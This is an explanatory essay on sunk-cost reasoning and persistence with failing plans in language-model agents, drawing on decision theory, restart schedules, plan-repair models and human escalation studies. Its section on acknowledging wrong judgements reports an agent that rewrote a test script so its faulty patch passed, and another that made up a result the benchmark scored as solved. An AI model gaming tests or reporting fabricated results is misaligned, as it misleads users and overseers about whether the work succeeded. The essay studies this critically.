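# Sunk-cost reasoning and persistence with failing plans in language-model agents

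## Sunk costs, escalation of commitment and language-model agents

People often keep investing in a chosen course of action after evidence that it is failing, a pattern that organisational researchers have studied since the 1970s and call escalation of commitment. Economists use the term sunk cost for money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover. Language-model agents are language models that act in steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Their behaviour looks similar, in that they retry broken strategies, repeat failed actions and keep a first plan too long. It is unclear whether they do so for the same reasons as people. This matters in practice because organisations have remedies for escalation, such as handing the decision to somebody new or fixing in advance the point at which a project ends, and these may or may not work for software agents.

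*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that had to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. A user had reported that MultiValueField, a form field that combines several smaller ones, failed to enforce the smaller fields that a form marks as required. Given the report and the code, the agent focused on the class the user had named and patched its validation logic. It never looked in another file, boundfield.py, where the fault lay in the code that handles the attributes of form widgets.

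Wrong first guesses are common, and they become a problem when an agent sticks with them. Liu and colleagues also describe runs in which an agent repeatedly edits one fragment of code without fixing the defect, producing nearly identical patches that differ in a variable name or the position of a condition. *AgentForge* (2026) reports similar behavior in a coding system that kept modifying one function although the error traces pointed to dependencies further downstream. Suppose the Django run continues this way. The agent has spent thirty steps on the validation method and rewritten it three times, but the test still fails and the agent still hasn't opened boundfield.py.

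The thirty steps are a sunk cost because the computing time and the user's waiting time are gone, whatever the agent does next. The script that reproduces the bug is still useful, since it can test a fix in any file, and so is the knowledge that three particular edits do not work. The first rewrite of the method was not escalation of commitment, because the agent had no evidence yet against its plan, but a fourth would be, because the tests have since failed.

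De-escalation means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course. Here the agent could abandon the task and tell the user that it found no fix, or it could undo its edits and look for other places where Django handles required fields. The second option is a strategy switch, a change of approach within a run. If the agent drops its whole plan and makes a new one for the same goal, it is replanning.

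A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for ending a course of action. The Django agent's rule might be that if the test still fails after three edits to one function, the agent undoes them and searches the rest of the code. Such a rule helps because it is set before there is any work to defend.

Such a rule can also be too strict and cause the opposite error, premature stopping, in which an agent gives up or changes course when continuing would have succeeded. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark that makes agents plan with large collections of tools and blocks some of the tools, describes a model that often stops once its current branch no longer looks useful, although every blocked task still has at least one workable path. Liu and colleagues categorize a related fault as blind strategy switching, in which an agent drops its approach after a failed attempt and tries an unrelated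 one, leaving fragments of fixes scattered across the code.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measures staying with a goal too long and leaving it too early on one scale. The player in its task works towards a goal and receives offers that may make another goal more attractive. The indifference point is the calculated value of abandoning the current goal at which the player is equally likely to stay or leave. If it is zero, the player leaves just as leaving becomes the better choice. A positive value means the player stays too long, and a negative value means it leaves too early. The scale rightly doesn't treat persistence itself as an error, because continuing makes sense whenever the remaining expected gain, minus the remaining cost, is greater than the value of the best alternative.

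### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, manages the history and sets the limits. *Components of A Coding Agent* compares the model to an engine and the harness to a scaffold that manages context, tools, prompts, state and control flow.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle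 repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another call. A run is one attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of actions and observations.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes a single turn of the cycle as

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where Cₜ is the context at step t (the text the model can see when it chooses its next action), aₜ is the action, oₜ is the observation that comes back, and ⊕ stands for appending. Almost every harness does this literally. It copies the action word for word, and it does so when the action has failed as well. After a failed edit, the next context therefore holds the exact text of that edit followed by the error message.

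The harness also limits how long a run can last. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives its coding agent a budget of 100 steps, after which the run ends whatever state the code is in. This stopping rule is crude because it depends only on the number of steps taken, not on how well the plan is going. Some harnesses also check whether the agent is repeating itself.

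A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a run with hundreds of tool calls may exceed that limit. Harnesses therefore use context compression, which replaces older parts of the run with a summary. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote the summary itself, and the harness started the next stretch of the run from it. The current version instead uses a shorter list of items, one of which contains the model's understanding of the earlier conversation in encrypted form. Compression matters for persistence because, as *DeLoop* (2026) notes, the agent no longer sees the earlier calls word for word once a summary has replaced them. It may then repeat a failed command because the record of the failure is gone.

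Codex sends the server a complete request at every step, so that the server need not store the conversation. The agent's past work therefore reaches the model only as text in the context (or, after compression in Codex, as an encrypted replacement for that text). Even the agent's edits to files can affect its next choice only if the context mentions them or the agent reads the files again. A person who has spent two years on a project remembers the work and has colleagues who remember whose idea it was, but the model has no other memory to check the transcript against. An experimenter can therefore shorten the transcript's entries, reword them, credit them to someone else or invent them.

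Agents may still be susceptible to sunk costs. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people refusing to waste what they have already spent. A transcript full of effort could well trigger the same response in an agent, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Three explanations for one behaviour

From outside, the fourth rewrite of the validation method looks the same whatever produced it. To see how different the causes can be, let *p* be the agent's estimate of the chance that its present plan will succeed, *v* the value of success, *c* the cost still to come and *a* the value of the best alternative. An agent that looks only ahead continues when

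*pv* − *c* > *a*

and the amount already spent, *s*, appears nowhere. These symbols describe a pattern of choices. They do not require that the model carry out any such sum.

An agent that treats past spending as a reason in itself to continue behaves as though the left-hand side contained an extra term, *ks*, with *k* greater than zero. Even if it estimates the plan's prospects accurately, it continues after thirty steps to avoid wasting them, and it would be more willing to stop after three.

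An agent with a mistaken belief can still follow the forward-looking rule, but it gets *p* wrong. In another of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, on the mathematics library SymPy, a crash report ended in the file radsimp.py, where the code tried to take the first element of an empty tuple. The agent edited that file, although the cause was upstream in sqrtdenest.py, which had passed the empty tuple along. A human programmer might well have started in the same place. Shen and colleagues follow a similar case in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent confirmed a bug in the spacing of subfigures, read the class concerned, and then turned to a different part of the code, thinking the spacing must be handled there. The search itself was harmless, but the agent's commitment to a wrong hypothesis did damage. An agent in this position persists because continuing looks worthwhile, and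 its past effort may play no part in the decision.

An agent can repeat an action without weighing whether to continue. A model chooses its next words based on the text already in its context, so it can simply copy an earlier tool call. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that typed the command HEAD NORTH into a terminal session three times. It distinguishes this kind of repetitive action, the same call with the same arguments, from stagnant reasoning, in which an agent's successive thoughts hardly change. Stagnant reasoning is harder to classify, because an agent that repeats a plan may still rate it highly or may be copying its own last paragraph.

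Escalation requires evidence of failure, and that evidence may come late. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, mark three moments in a failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovers, and the first visible sign that something is wrong. In their worked example, these fall at steps 4, 7 and 14. From step 4 to step 13 the agent is following a plan that will fail, but it has seen no visible sign of this, so its persistence is hard to call escalation before step 14. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, similarly count a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available to the agent at that point.

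### Observations that tell them apart

An agent's stated reasons are not enough to establish whether sunk costs influenced its choice. "Too much work has gone into this to stop now" might reflect a real influence or be a stock phrase from the training data. A better test is to change one factor in the situation, hold the others constant, and see whether the agent's persistence changes.

| What the experimenter changes | What stays the same | If persistence falls, the likely cause is |
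|---|---|---|
| The amount of past work, say from thirty steps to three | The findings so far and the plan's prospects | Weight given to past spending |
| A false claim that supports the plan, which the experimenter corrects | The amount of past work | Mistaken belief |
| The exact text of the failed action, which a description replaces | The amount of past work and the facts about the failure | Mere repetition |

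Changing the amount of past work shown to a model also changes the length of the text, which might itself affect what the model does next. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) therefore places one of two histories in the model's context and compares the results. The dead-end history records earlier work on a path that cannot reach the answer, and the neutral history has a similar length and structure. However, the dead-end history is full of material about the dead end, which could make that path look more promising or supply phrases to copy. To isolate the effect of past work, an experimenter would have to keep the findings fixed and vary only the amount of work it took to get them.

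The same work also compares conditions in which the context presents past work as the agent's own or as someone else's. This contrast comes from research on people, where the responsibility effect is the tendency of those who made the original decision to persist more strongly than those who inherited it. A difference between the two conditions would suggest something like self-justification, but sunk-cost weighting would remain possible without one, since people can be reluctant to waste a stranger's money too.

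The test for mistaken belief instead changes the agent's belief and leaves its past work the same. A researcher would give the Django agent good evidence that the validation method is sound and keep all thirty steps in its context. If the agent persisted because of a wrong estimate, it should now look elsewhere. If it persisted to protect its past work, it has as much to protect as before, although sufficiently strong evidence could outweigh that too. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) takes a related approach with coding agents, checking whether individual claims in an agent's reasoning are correct and then confirming their effect on the patch.

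To study repetition, Gumaan pairs the same call with an error message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement, and measures how likely the model is to write that call again, compared with before the call was in the context. If the likelihood rises even after the neutral acknowledgement, the presence of the text is enough to encourage repetition, without any belief about whether the call succeeded or failed.

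All of these can occur in the same run. An agent may start with a mistaken diagnosis, fill its context with attempts based on it, and keep copying those attempts after the evidence no longer supports the diagnosis. Correcting the diagnosis would then help only if it happened early. Replacing the agent would not reveal much about the cause by itself, because a new agent with an empty context lacks the old agent's history of resource use, its beliefs and its wording all at once.

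### Acknowledging a wrong judgement

Persistence also bears on intellectual honesty, because to abandon a plan for good reason, an agent has to acknowledge evidence against its own earlier judgement. Agents can avoid doing so. In another Django run that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent's first patch failed the tests. The agent left the patch alone and changed the test script, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage". In effect, it removed the evidence that its code was faulty. Rahman and colleagues show a run in which an agent made up a result that it should have computed, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. A user who saw only the outcome would have no reason to doubt it.

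An agent can also change course without acknowledging a mistake. It might move to boundfield.py and leave three useless edits in the validation method, without ever writing that its diagnosis was wrong. An agent that reaches its step limit stops without judging the plan. It therefore helps to record what an agent does separately from what it admits. Zhao and colleagues do this by noting both the activity that fills the rest of a failed run and the agent's "failure awareness", meaning whether it explicitly recognises that the run has gone wrong.

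## Theory: when to continue, repair, start again or stop

To apply the forward-looking rule, *pv* − *c* > *a*, suppose that finishing a task is worth 100 steps of effort. The agent's old plan needs 30 more steps and has a 10% chance of working, so continuing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 30 = −20. A new plan would need 40 steps and has a 50% chance of working, so switching is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = +10. Stopping is worth 0. The agent should therefore switch, however many steps it has already spent on the old plan.

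Past work can still change which plan is best because of what it has produced. Suppose the earlier steps have brought the old plan to within 5 steps of completion, and it now has a 20% chance of working. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = +15, which is more than the new plan is worth. An agent that was given the same nearly finished work, and had done none of it, should also continue, so this is not a sunk-cost error. An observer could easily mistake it for one, since the agent has put in a lot of work and the plan will probably fail.

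Biologists had the same argument about parental care. Trivers proposed in 1972 that parents favour the offspring in which they have invested more. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that parents do better to favour an older offspring because it needs less from then on. Gwern Branwen's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts a test by Maestripieri and Alleva in which mice behaved as the forward-looking rule recommends. Some mothers had nursed eight pups for eight days and lost four of them a few hours before a male intruder arrived. They defended their litters no more fiercely than mothers that had only ever had four, although they had invested about twice as much. Mothers that still had eight pups fought harder than either group.

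### What failed attempts reveal

The first example simply assumed the 10% figure. An agent has to estimate its chances, and its own failed attempts are the most obvious evidence.

Suppose an approach is sound with probability 1/2. A sound approach succeeds on half of its tries, and an unsound one never succeeds. A run of *n* failures then has probability (1/2)ⁿ if the approach is sound and probability 1 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives

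P(sound after *n* failures) = ½(½)ⁿ / [½(½)ⁿ + ½] = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

The probability that the approach can work falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one failure, 1/9 after three and 1/33 after five. The chance that the next try succeeds is half that, so after three failures it is 1/18.

We can use these numbers to derive a stopping rule. Suppose each try takes 5 steps, success is still worth 100, and the agent has an alternative worth +10 that remains available. Success would then gain the agent 90 over the alternative, so another try is worthwhile if 90 times the chance of success is more than 5, which means a chance above 1/18. After two failures the chance is 1/10, so the agent should try again. After three it is exactly 1/18, and the two options are equally good. After four the agent should take the alternative. If each try took only one step, the same calculation would allow six failures. A limit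 of three edits, like the one imagined for the Django agent, is therefore reasonable for some tasks and much too strict for others.

The calculation assumes that each try is a new one. The nearly identical patches that Liu and colleagues found are closer to one try repeated several times. Their failure provides little more evidence about the general approach than the first failure did, but another copy has almost no chance of working. The right response may be to keep the approach and try something different within it.

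Failure doesn't always make the next step less promising, either. Suppose an agent thinks a fault is equally likely to be in one of the ten files in a folder or somewhere else, and it reads the files one by one. After *k* clean files, the chance that the fault is in the folder has fallen from 1/2 to (10 − *k*)/(20 − *k*), but the chance that the next file contains it has risen from 1/20 to 1/(20 − *k*). After nine clean files both are 1/11, so the agent has more reason to open the next file than it had to open the first, even though the fault is probably elsewhere.

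Economists use the term "hazard" for the chance that the next bit of effort succeeds, given that nothing has succeeded yet. The hazard rises in the folder example and falls in the example of the doubtful approach. In a passage that Branwen quotes, McAfee and colleagues point out that past investment is irrelevant to a rational decision only if the hazard is constant. Otherwise, the amount already invested is evidence about how much more effort is needed.

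### Starting again

An agent often doesn't know its hazard. Computer scientists have worked out how to handle this for a simpler kind of search. A Las Vegas algorithm always returns a correct answer but takes a random amount of time. Suppose one takes 5 steps on a quarter of its runs and 1,000 steps on the rest, so that it needs 751 steps on average. If every run is cut off after 5 steps and restarted with new random choices, the algorithm needs four runs on average, or 20 steps.

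When the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to use the same cutoff *t* every time and to choose the *t* that minimises

E[min(*T*, *t*)] / P(*T* ≤ *t*)

where *T* is the running time. The top is the average time that one run uses up, and the bottom is the chance that the run finishes before the cutoff. If every run takes exactly 30 steps, any cutoff below 30 is a disaster, because no run ever finishes. If the hazard is constant, restarting neither helps nor hurts.

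In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman solved the case where the distribution is unknown. Their schedule runs the algorithm for 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. Whenever two runs of one length have ended without success, a run of twice that length follows. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen’s Inequalities* (Scaman, 2023) restates their guarantee that, for any distribution, the expected time is of order ℓ log ℓ, where ℓ is the expected time of the best strategy for that distribution. Luby and colleagues also proved that this bound is tight in the worst case.

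The logarithm comes from how the schedule divides its time. The first seven runs consist of four runs of one step, two of two steps and one of four steps, so each length gets four steps in total. The same holds at every later stage. Whatever the right cutoff is, the schedule spends an equal share of its time on runs of about that length, and the number of shares grows only with the logarithm of the longest run. In the example above, the first 80 steps of the schedule contain three runs long enough to succeed, which gives a 58% chance of having finished. Someone who knew the right cutoff could fit sixteen such runs into the same 80 steps, which would give a 99% chance.

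*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies the schedule to planners that find a robot's path by random sampling. It looks for restart times that keep the average search short and make very long searches rarer.

These results are weak grounds for restarting agents early and often, because agents meet the theorem's conditions badly. A Las Vegas algorithm returns only correct answers, but an agent may hand in a made-up result, as in the run that Rahman and colleagues describe. The theorem also requires each run to be independent of the others. A model that starts again with an empty context has the same weights and task description, and it may well make the same wrong diagnosis. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the model cannot solve the task, and that otherwise it succeeds on half of its runs. Applied to whole runs, the earlier formula then gives the sixth run a 1/66 chance of success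 after five failures. Only trials can show whether restarting an agent makes its next run independent of the earlier ones.

### Repairing a plan or replacing it

A restart throws everything away, including the script that reproduces the bug. Often only part of a plan has failed, and the agent can repair it. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, November 2026) models this choice mathematically. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses possible holdings whose value the paper's themes could affect.

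The model begins with a plan of *n* actions, some of which depend on others. A disruption, such as a cancelled flight or a tool that stops responding, breaks one or more actions. Everything that depends on a broken action now needs checking as well. The damage depth *d* is the share of the plan that is either broken or downstream of something broken, so it runs from 0 to 1. The agent's three options are worth

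repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *C*ᵣ(*d*) − σ*D*ᵣ(*d*)

replan: *V* − *C*ₚ − σ*D*ₚ

abandon: *W*

Here *V* is the value of the best plan available after the disruption. A repaired plan is worth Δ(*d*) less because it has to work around the existing plan. *C*ᵣ(*d*) and *C*ₚ are the costs of working out the repair and the new plan. *D*ᵣ(*d*) and *D*ₚ measure how much each revision changes the plan, counted in actions. *W* is the value of doing something else, such as handing the task to a person.

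The remaining term, σ, which Tewari calls the stability price, is how much each changed action disrupts people or other agents who rely on the old plan. If a user has approved an itinerary and two colleagues have booked around it, an otherwise better itinerary that changes every leg may not be better for them.

The proof is short. Subtract the value of replanning from the value of repair:

φ(*d*) = *C*ₚ − *C*ᵣ(*d*) − Δ(*d*) + σ[*D*ₚ − *D*ᵣ(*d*)]

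With no damage, φ is positive, because repair then takes no work, while making a new plan does. As the damage deepens, repair takes more work, gives a worse result and changes more of the plan, so φ keeps falling. It can therefore cross zero at most once, at a threshold *d*\*. The agent repairs when the damage is below *d*\* and replans when it is above. If the new plan is worth less than *W*, the agent doesn't replan, and it repairs until repair is also worth less than *W*. If σ is high enough, φ never reaches zero and repair is better than replanning however deep the damage.

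With Tewari's baseline numbers, the stability price strongly affects the threshold. The plan has 30 actions, *V* is 40 and *W* is 20. A new plan costs 3 to make and changes 24 actions. A repair costs 6*d*^1.2, loses 8*d*^1.5 in quality and changes 7.5*d* actions. If a disruption damages half of the plan (*d* = 0.5), the repair costs 2.6, loses 2.8 in quality and changes 3.75 actions.

| Stability price σ | Value of repair at *d* = 0.5 | Value of a new plan | Threshold *d*\* |
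|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 34.2 | 34.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 1 (always repair) |

When nobody relies on the plan, the agent should replace it once about a third is damaged. With a penalty of 0.2 for disrupting people who rely on the plan, it should keep repairing until the damage reaches 60%. When exactly half the plan is damaged, the agent should replace it if the penalty is below about 0.12 and repair it if the penalty is higher. If we ignore the disruption to other people, the repaired plan is worse than a new one in every row of the table. If the outside option is worth 30 and the penalty is 0.4, the agent should never replace the plan. It should repair damage up to about two thirds of the plan and abandon the task beyond that.

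The shape of a plan determines how far damage spreads. If a randomly chosen action breaks, the expected number of actions to check is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions and *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. In a plan of 30 actions where each depends on the one before, the expected number is 15.5. With three separate chains of ten it is 5.5, and with no dependencies it is 1. The Django agent's plan was almost entirely serial, since every edit depended on the diagnosis that the validation method was at fault. When that diagnosis proved false, almost nothing was left to repair. The comparison is loose because Tewari's agent is told of a disruption, while the Django agent had to work out for itself that its diagnosis was false.

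Working this out also uses resources, and Tewari shows that it is worthwhile only when the answer could change the decision. In the baseline case with σ = 0, suppose the damage is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. An agent that doesn't check the damage should replan, for a value of 37.0. An agent that checks first repairs the shallow damage and replans after the deep damage, for an average value of 38.2, so checking is worth up to 1.2. If the damage is certain to be above the threshold, checking is worth nothing, and the crude rule "always replan" is optimal.

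Tewari checked the model's results with a separate program that recomputed them from the payoffs, using 3,946 randomly drawn cases for the threshold result, and found no violations. This guards against algebra mistakes but does not show that real agents face costs of this shape. Tewari ran no experiments with agents and fitted no parameters to data. The nearest outside evidence is a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, in which agents revise travel itineraries after disruptions. Tewari reports that repair preserved 86–92% of the itinerary and replanning 57–65%, and that one form of repair won or tied on success except when several disruptions came together and the strongest language model did the replanning. These findings fit Tewari's model, but they would fit many other models too.

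The idea that changing a plan has drawbacks is older than language models. In 2006, Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina introduced plan stability, measured by the distance between an old plan and its replacement. They argued informally that stability is valuable because observers and cooperating agents depend on predictable plans. In one of their test domains, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66%. They studied how to preserve a plan, and Tewari adds an account of when doing so is worthwhile.

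Another line of work concerns when an agent should reconsider its intentions. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treated intentions as commitments, and Tewari traces the stability price to that account. In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which rarely reconsider, with cautious ones in changing environments. Schut and Wooldridge later derived policies for reconsideration from decision theory. This literature treats reconsideration as a single choice and does not distinguish repairing a plan from replacing it.

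### Keeping a plan one would not choose afresh

None of Tewari's payoffs contains a term for past spending, yet keeping an inferior plan can still be the right choice in the model. Suppose an agent has ten stages left, and a change in its surroundings makes each stage take one step more than it would under a new plan. Repairing the old plan takes 12 steps, and making a new one takes 15. Keeping the old plan wastes only 10 steps, so the agent should keep it, even though it would choose the new plan if both were already available. If a second disruption doubles the waste to 20 steps, the agent should repair or replace the plan.

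Tewari proves a general version of this for disruptions that arrive over time. If every revision carries at least some fixed penalty, the best policy is to carry on when the mismatch between plan and world is small enough. Economists see the same pattern in firms that face a fixed cost whenever they adjust. So an agent keeping to a second-best plan is weak evidence of sunk-cost reasoning unless the experimenter also shows that the penalty for switching was small.

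In the model, each repair adds what Tewari calls patch debt, a running cost of working with a plan that has been patched before. Once that debt outweighs the extra cost of a new plan, the agent should rebuild. If the debt is smaller, patching forever can be optimal. The assumption that debt always grows is questionable, as Tewari acknowledges, because a good repair can tidy up earlier ones.

Making a new plan takes less effort as language models improve. In the theoretical model, if replanning took no effort, the only reason to keep a damaged plan would be that others depend on it. If nobody did, the agent should replan after every disturbance that would take any effort to repair. So as planning gets easier, it becomes harder to justify an agent working alone sticking with a damaged plan for long.

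### The case for honouring sunk costs

Some economists and philosophers go further and defend people who let past spending influence them. Judging their arguments requires a definition of honouring sunk costs. According to Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, you honour sunk costs if you choose one option over another but would have chosen the other, all else equal, had you never sunk the costs. Doody's example is someone with a $100 opera ticket who would rather stay at home, and would do so without hesitation had they found the ticket, but feels they ought to go because they paid. By this test, neither the agent five steps from completion nor the one that tolerates a slightly wasteful plan honours sunk costs, because both would make the same choice if the past work had taken no effort.

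In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that letting sunk costs influence behaviour is often rational because of the information they carry, concerns about reputation, and limits on money and time. The argument from information is the one about hazards, and it applies fully to agents, but past failures can count against a plan as well as for it.

Limited time matters to agents too, because harnesses cut runs off. Suppose an agent has 100 steps in all. Its old plan needs 25 more steps and has a 30% chance of success, which makes it worth +5. A new plan needs 40 steps and has a 50% chance, which makes it worth +10. At step 50 the agent should switch. At step 70 it should continue with the old plan, because only 30 steps are left and the new plan can't finish. An agent that becomes less willing to switch plans as a run goes on may therefore be behaving correctly, so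 a test that compares early choices with late ones can mistake correct behavior for sunk-cost reasoning. In both arguments, past spending matters only because it changes the estimate of *p* or removes an alternative, so the extra term *ks* can stay at zero.

Limited memory is a less obvious reason to take sunk costs into account. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics* (2011), accept that a rational agent with unlimited capacity to process information should ignore sunk costs, but people forget why they started things. As Branwen summarises the idea, someone may reason that their past self knew details that are now lost, and so respect the decision to invest. This could apply to language-model agents after context compression. If the summary records thirty steps of work on the validation method but leaves out the reasons for it, the agent might infer that it once had good reasons.

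That inference would be weak. A large budget approved in advance shows that somebody at the firm thought the project was worth it, but an agent's thirty steps add up one at a time and may show only that it kept going. If the harness kept the reasons for the plan in the summary, the agent wouldn't need to guess.

Branwen also reports a theory by Felix Hoeffler that people who stick with projects give up some immediate gains in exchange for faster learning. Someone who overrates new options and always moves to the most attractive one may never finish anything. An agent can overrate new plans too. If the 50% in the first example were really 15%, the new plan would be worth −25, and switching would be a mistake. To avoid that mistake, the agent needs a better estimate of the new plan's chances, which it can't get from the number of steps spent on the old plan. An agent also learns little for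 next time by finishing, unless something stores the lesson after the run.

Robert Nozick defends honouring sunk costs as a form of self-discipline. As Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) explains his argument, people who know they will follow through on their commitments choose them more carefully. This requires a future self who remembers the policy and fears its consequences. An agent whose context disappears at the end of the run has no such future self, and a designer who wants it to choose plans more carefully can change its instructions.

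Doody's own defence appeals to reputation. People want to tell a flattering story about their choices, and abandoning a project can reveal that they would have done better never to start it. Doody argues that social creatures who depend on being chosen as teammates can reasonably care about this. Even if an agent had a reputation to protect, its user would have little reason to want it to persist for that purpose. The user is better off hearing that the first diagnosis was wrong than watching the agent take another thirty steps to make it look right. Where other people rely on the agent's constancy, Tewari's stability price already counts this as a future cost.

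In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly makes the most direct appeal to the past. He argues that one may reasonably want other people's sacrifices not to have been in vain, and that one can sometimes bring this about by finishing what they began, which he calls redeeming their efforts. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) notes that Kelly is defending actions usually described as honouring sunk costs, more than the honouring of sunk costs as such. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* distinguishes sunk costs more sharply, counting a past investment as sunk only if nothing one does now or later can make a noteworthy difference to its value. Money spent on a concert ticket is sunk in this sense, and giving weight to it is irrational, but years of struggle are not sunk if a later choice could make them worthwhile.

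The past efforts that an agent might have reason to redeem are mostly other people's. A user who spent a week writing the validation method may prefer a fix that builds on it, even if the result is less elegant. That preference belongs in *v*, the value of success, and the agent can ask about it. The agent's own thirty steps are not worth redeeming unless somebody cares whether they were wasted.

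## Laboratory studies of people who persist with failing choices

Much of the research on escalation of commitment goes back to an experiment that the organisational researcher Barry Staw published in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Staw gave business students the role of an executive at a struggling company and had them invest its money twice, with good or bad news in between. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) gave language models the same task.

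### Staw's two divisions

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) worked from Staw's original materials and describe the task in detail in *Escalation Bias*. The task concerns a company that makes home and industrial appliances. Over ten years, the annual earnings of its two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, have fallen from about $15 million each to small losses. The board offers an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which must go to one division. Five years later in the story, the participant sees how both divisions have done and divides another $20 million between them in any proportion.

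Staw decided in advance which results participants would see. Some learned that the division given the extra money had returned to profit while the other had declined further, and the rest learned the opposite. In the version that Armstrong and colleagues reprint, the recovering division ends with a profit of $1.28 million and the declining one with a loss of $4.16 million. Staw also varied who had made the first decision, which gave four groups in all. Some participants chose the division themselves, while others read that somebody else had chosen it and made only the second allocation.

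Participants whose chosen division had failed gave it an average of 64.8% of the new money, or about $13.0 million. Those whose chosen division had succeeded gave it 46.0%, or $9.2 million. The division's performance made less difference to participants who had inherited the decision, and they gave the failing division far less than the people who had picked it, a pattern called the responsibility effect.

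In all four groups, somebody had already spent $10 million on the chosen division. Because this sunk cost never varied, Staw's experiment shows the effect of having made a decision but can't show whether people give weight to past spending itself. The effect of responsibility also has more than one possible explanation. People who chose a division presumably had reasons for it, and five bad years need not have refuted all those reasons, whereas people who inherited the choice had no such reasons. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2009 that a preference for the initial option contributes to escalation. The same problem would arise with an agent whose context contains its own arguments for a plan.

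The task also has no correct answer, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. Participants knew how each division had performed but not what another dollar would earn there, and one could reasonably invest in either, so giving 64.8% of the money to the failing division is not in itself an error. The evidence for a bias comes from comparing groups that saw the same accounts but divided the money differently.

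### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Testing for sunk costs directly requires varying what people have already spent. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, did this at the ticket window of the Ohio University Theater. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket paid either the normal $15 or a discounted $13 or $8, in random order. The experimenters dropped six people buying as couples, then collected colour-coded ticket stubs after each of ten plays.

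| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Those who had paid full price used more tickets in the first half of the season, about six months, but the difference then faded. The experiment is famous because it involved real money and real evenings out, but its evidence is weak. Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, with *t* values of 1.79 and 1.83, and neither result would have reached the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. The people who saved $7 also went as often as those who saved $2, although they had paid much less. A discount might simply have made the plays seem less worth seeing.

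The effect is much larger in the questionnaires. In one story, you are the president of an airline company that has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90% complete when another firm starts selling a plane that radar also cannot detect and that is faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish. In a second version, nobody has started work, and an employee suggests spending the last $1 million of the research budget on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students (17%) agreed.

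The two versions differ in more than past spending. In the first, $1 million finishes a nearly complete $10 million plane, while in the second it pays for a whole plane, which might be a poor one at that price. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and reran the second version with a budget of $10 million. Again 10 of 60 agreed, but the plane would now cost ten times as much to complete as in the first version. A cleaner comparison would give the president a plane that another company had built to 90% and abandoned, and ask whether to spend $1 million finishing it. The remaining cost and the finished plane would then be the same as in the first version, and only the past spending would differ.

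In another of their questions, you have bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, you discover that they fall on the same weekend, and you expect to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer count this among their purest evidence. But when they later changed the story so that a radio station was giving away either trip and nobody had spent anything, 44 of 86 students (51%) still chose Michigan. Perhaps students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite being told that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more.

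Knowing about sunk costs made no difference to the answers. Arkes and Blumer put the original ski question to three further groups, one of them a class of economics students who had covered sunk costs in lectures that term. About a third of each group chose Michigan.

### Why people might do it

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and they differ in when they expect people to persist most.

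| Explanation | Why people continue | When persistence should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping would admit that their decision was bad | They made the decision themselves and it went badly |
| Loss framing | A further loss hurts less when they are already losing | Continuing offers a chance to win the losses back |
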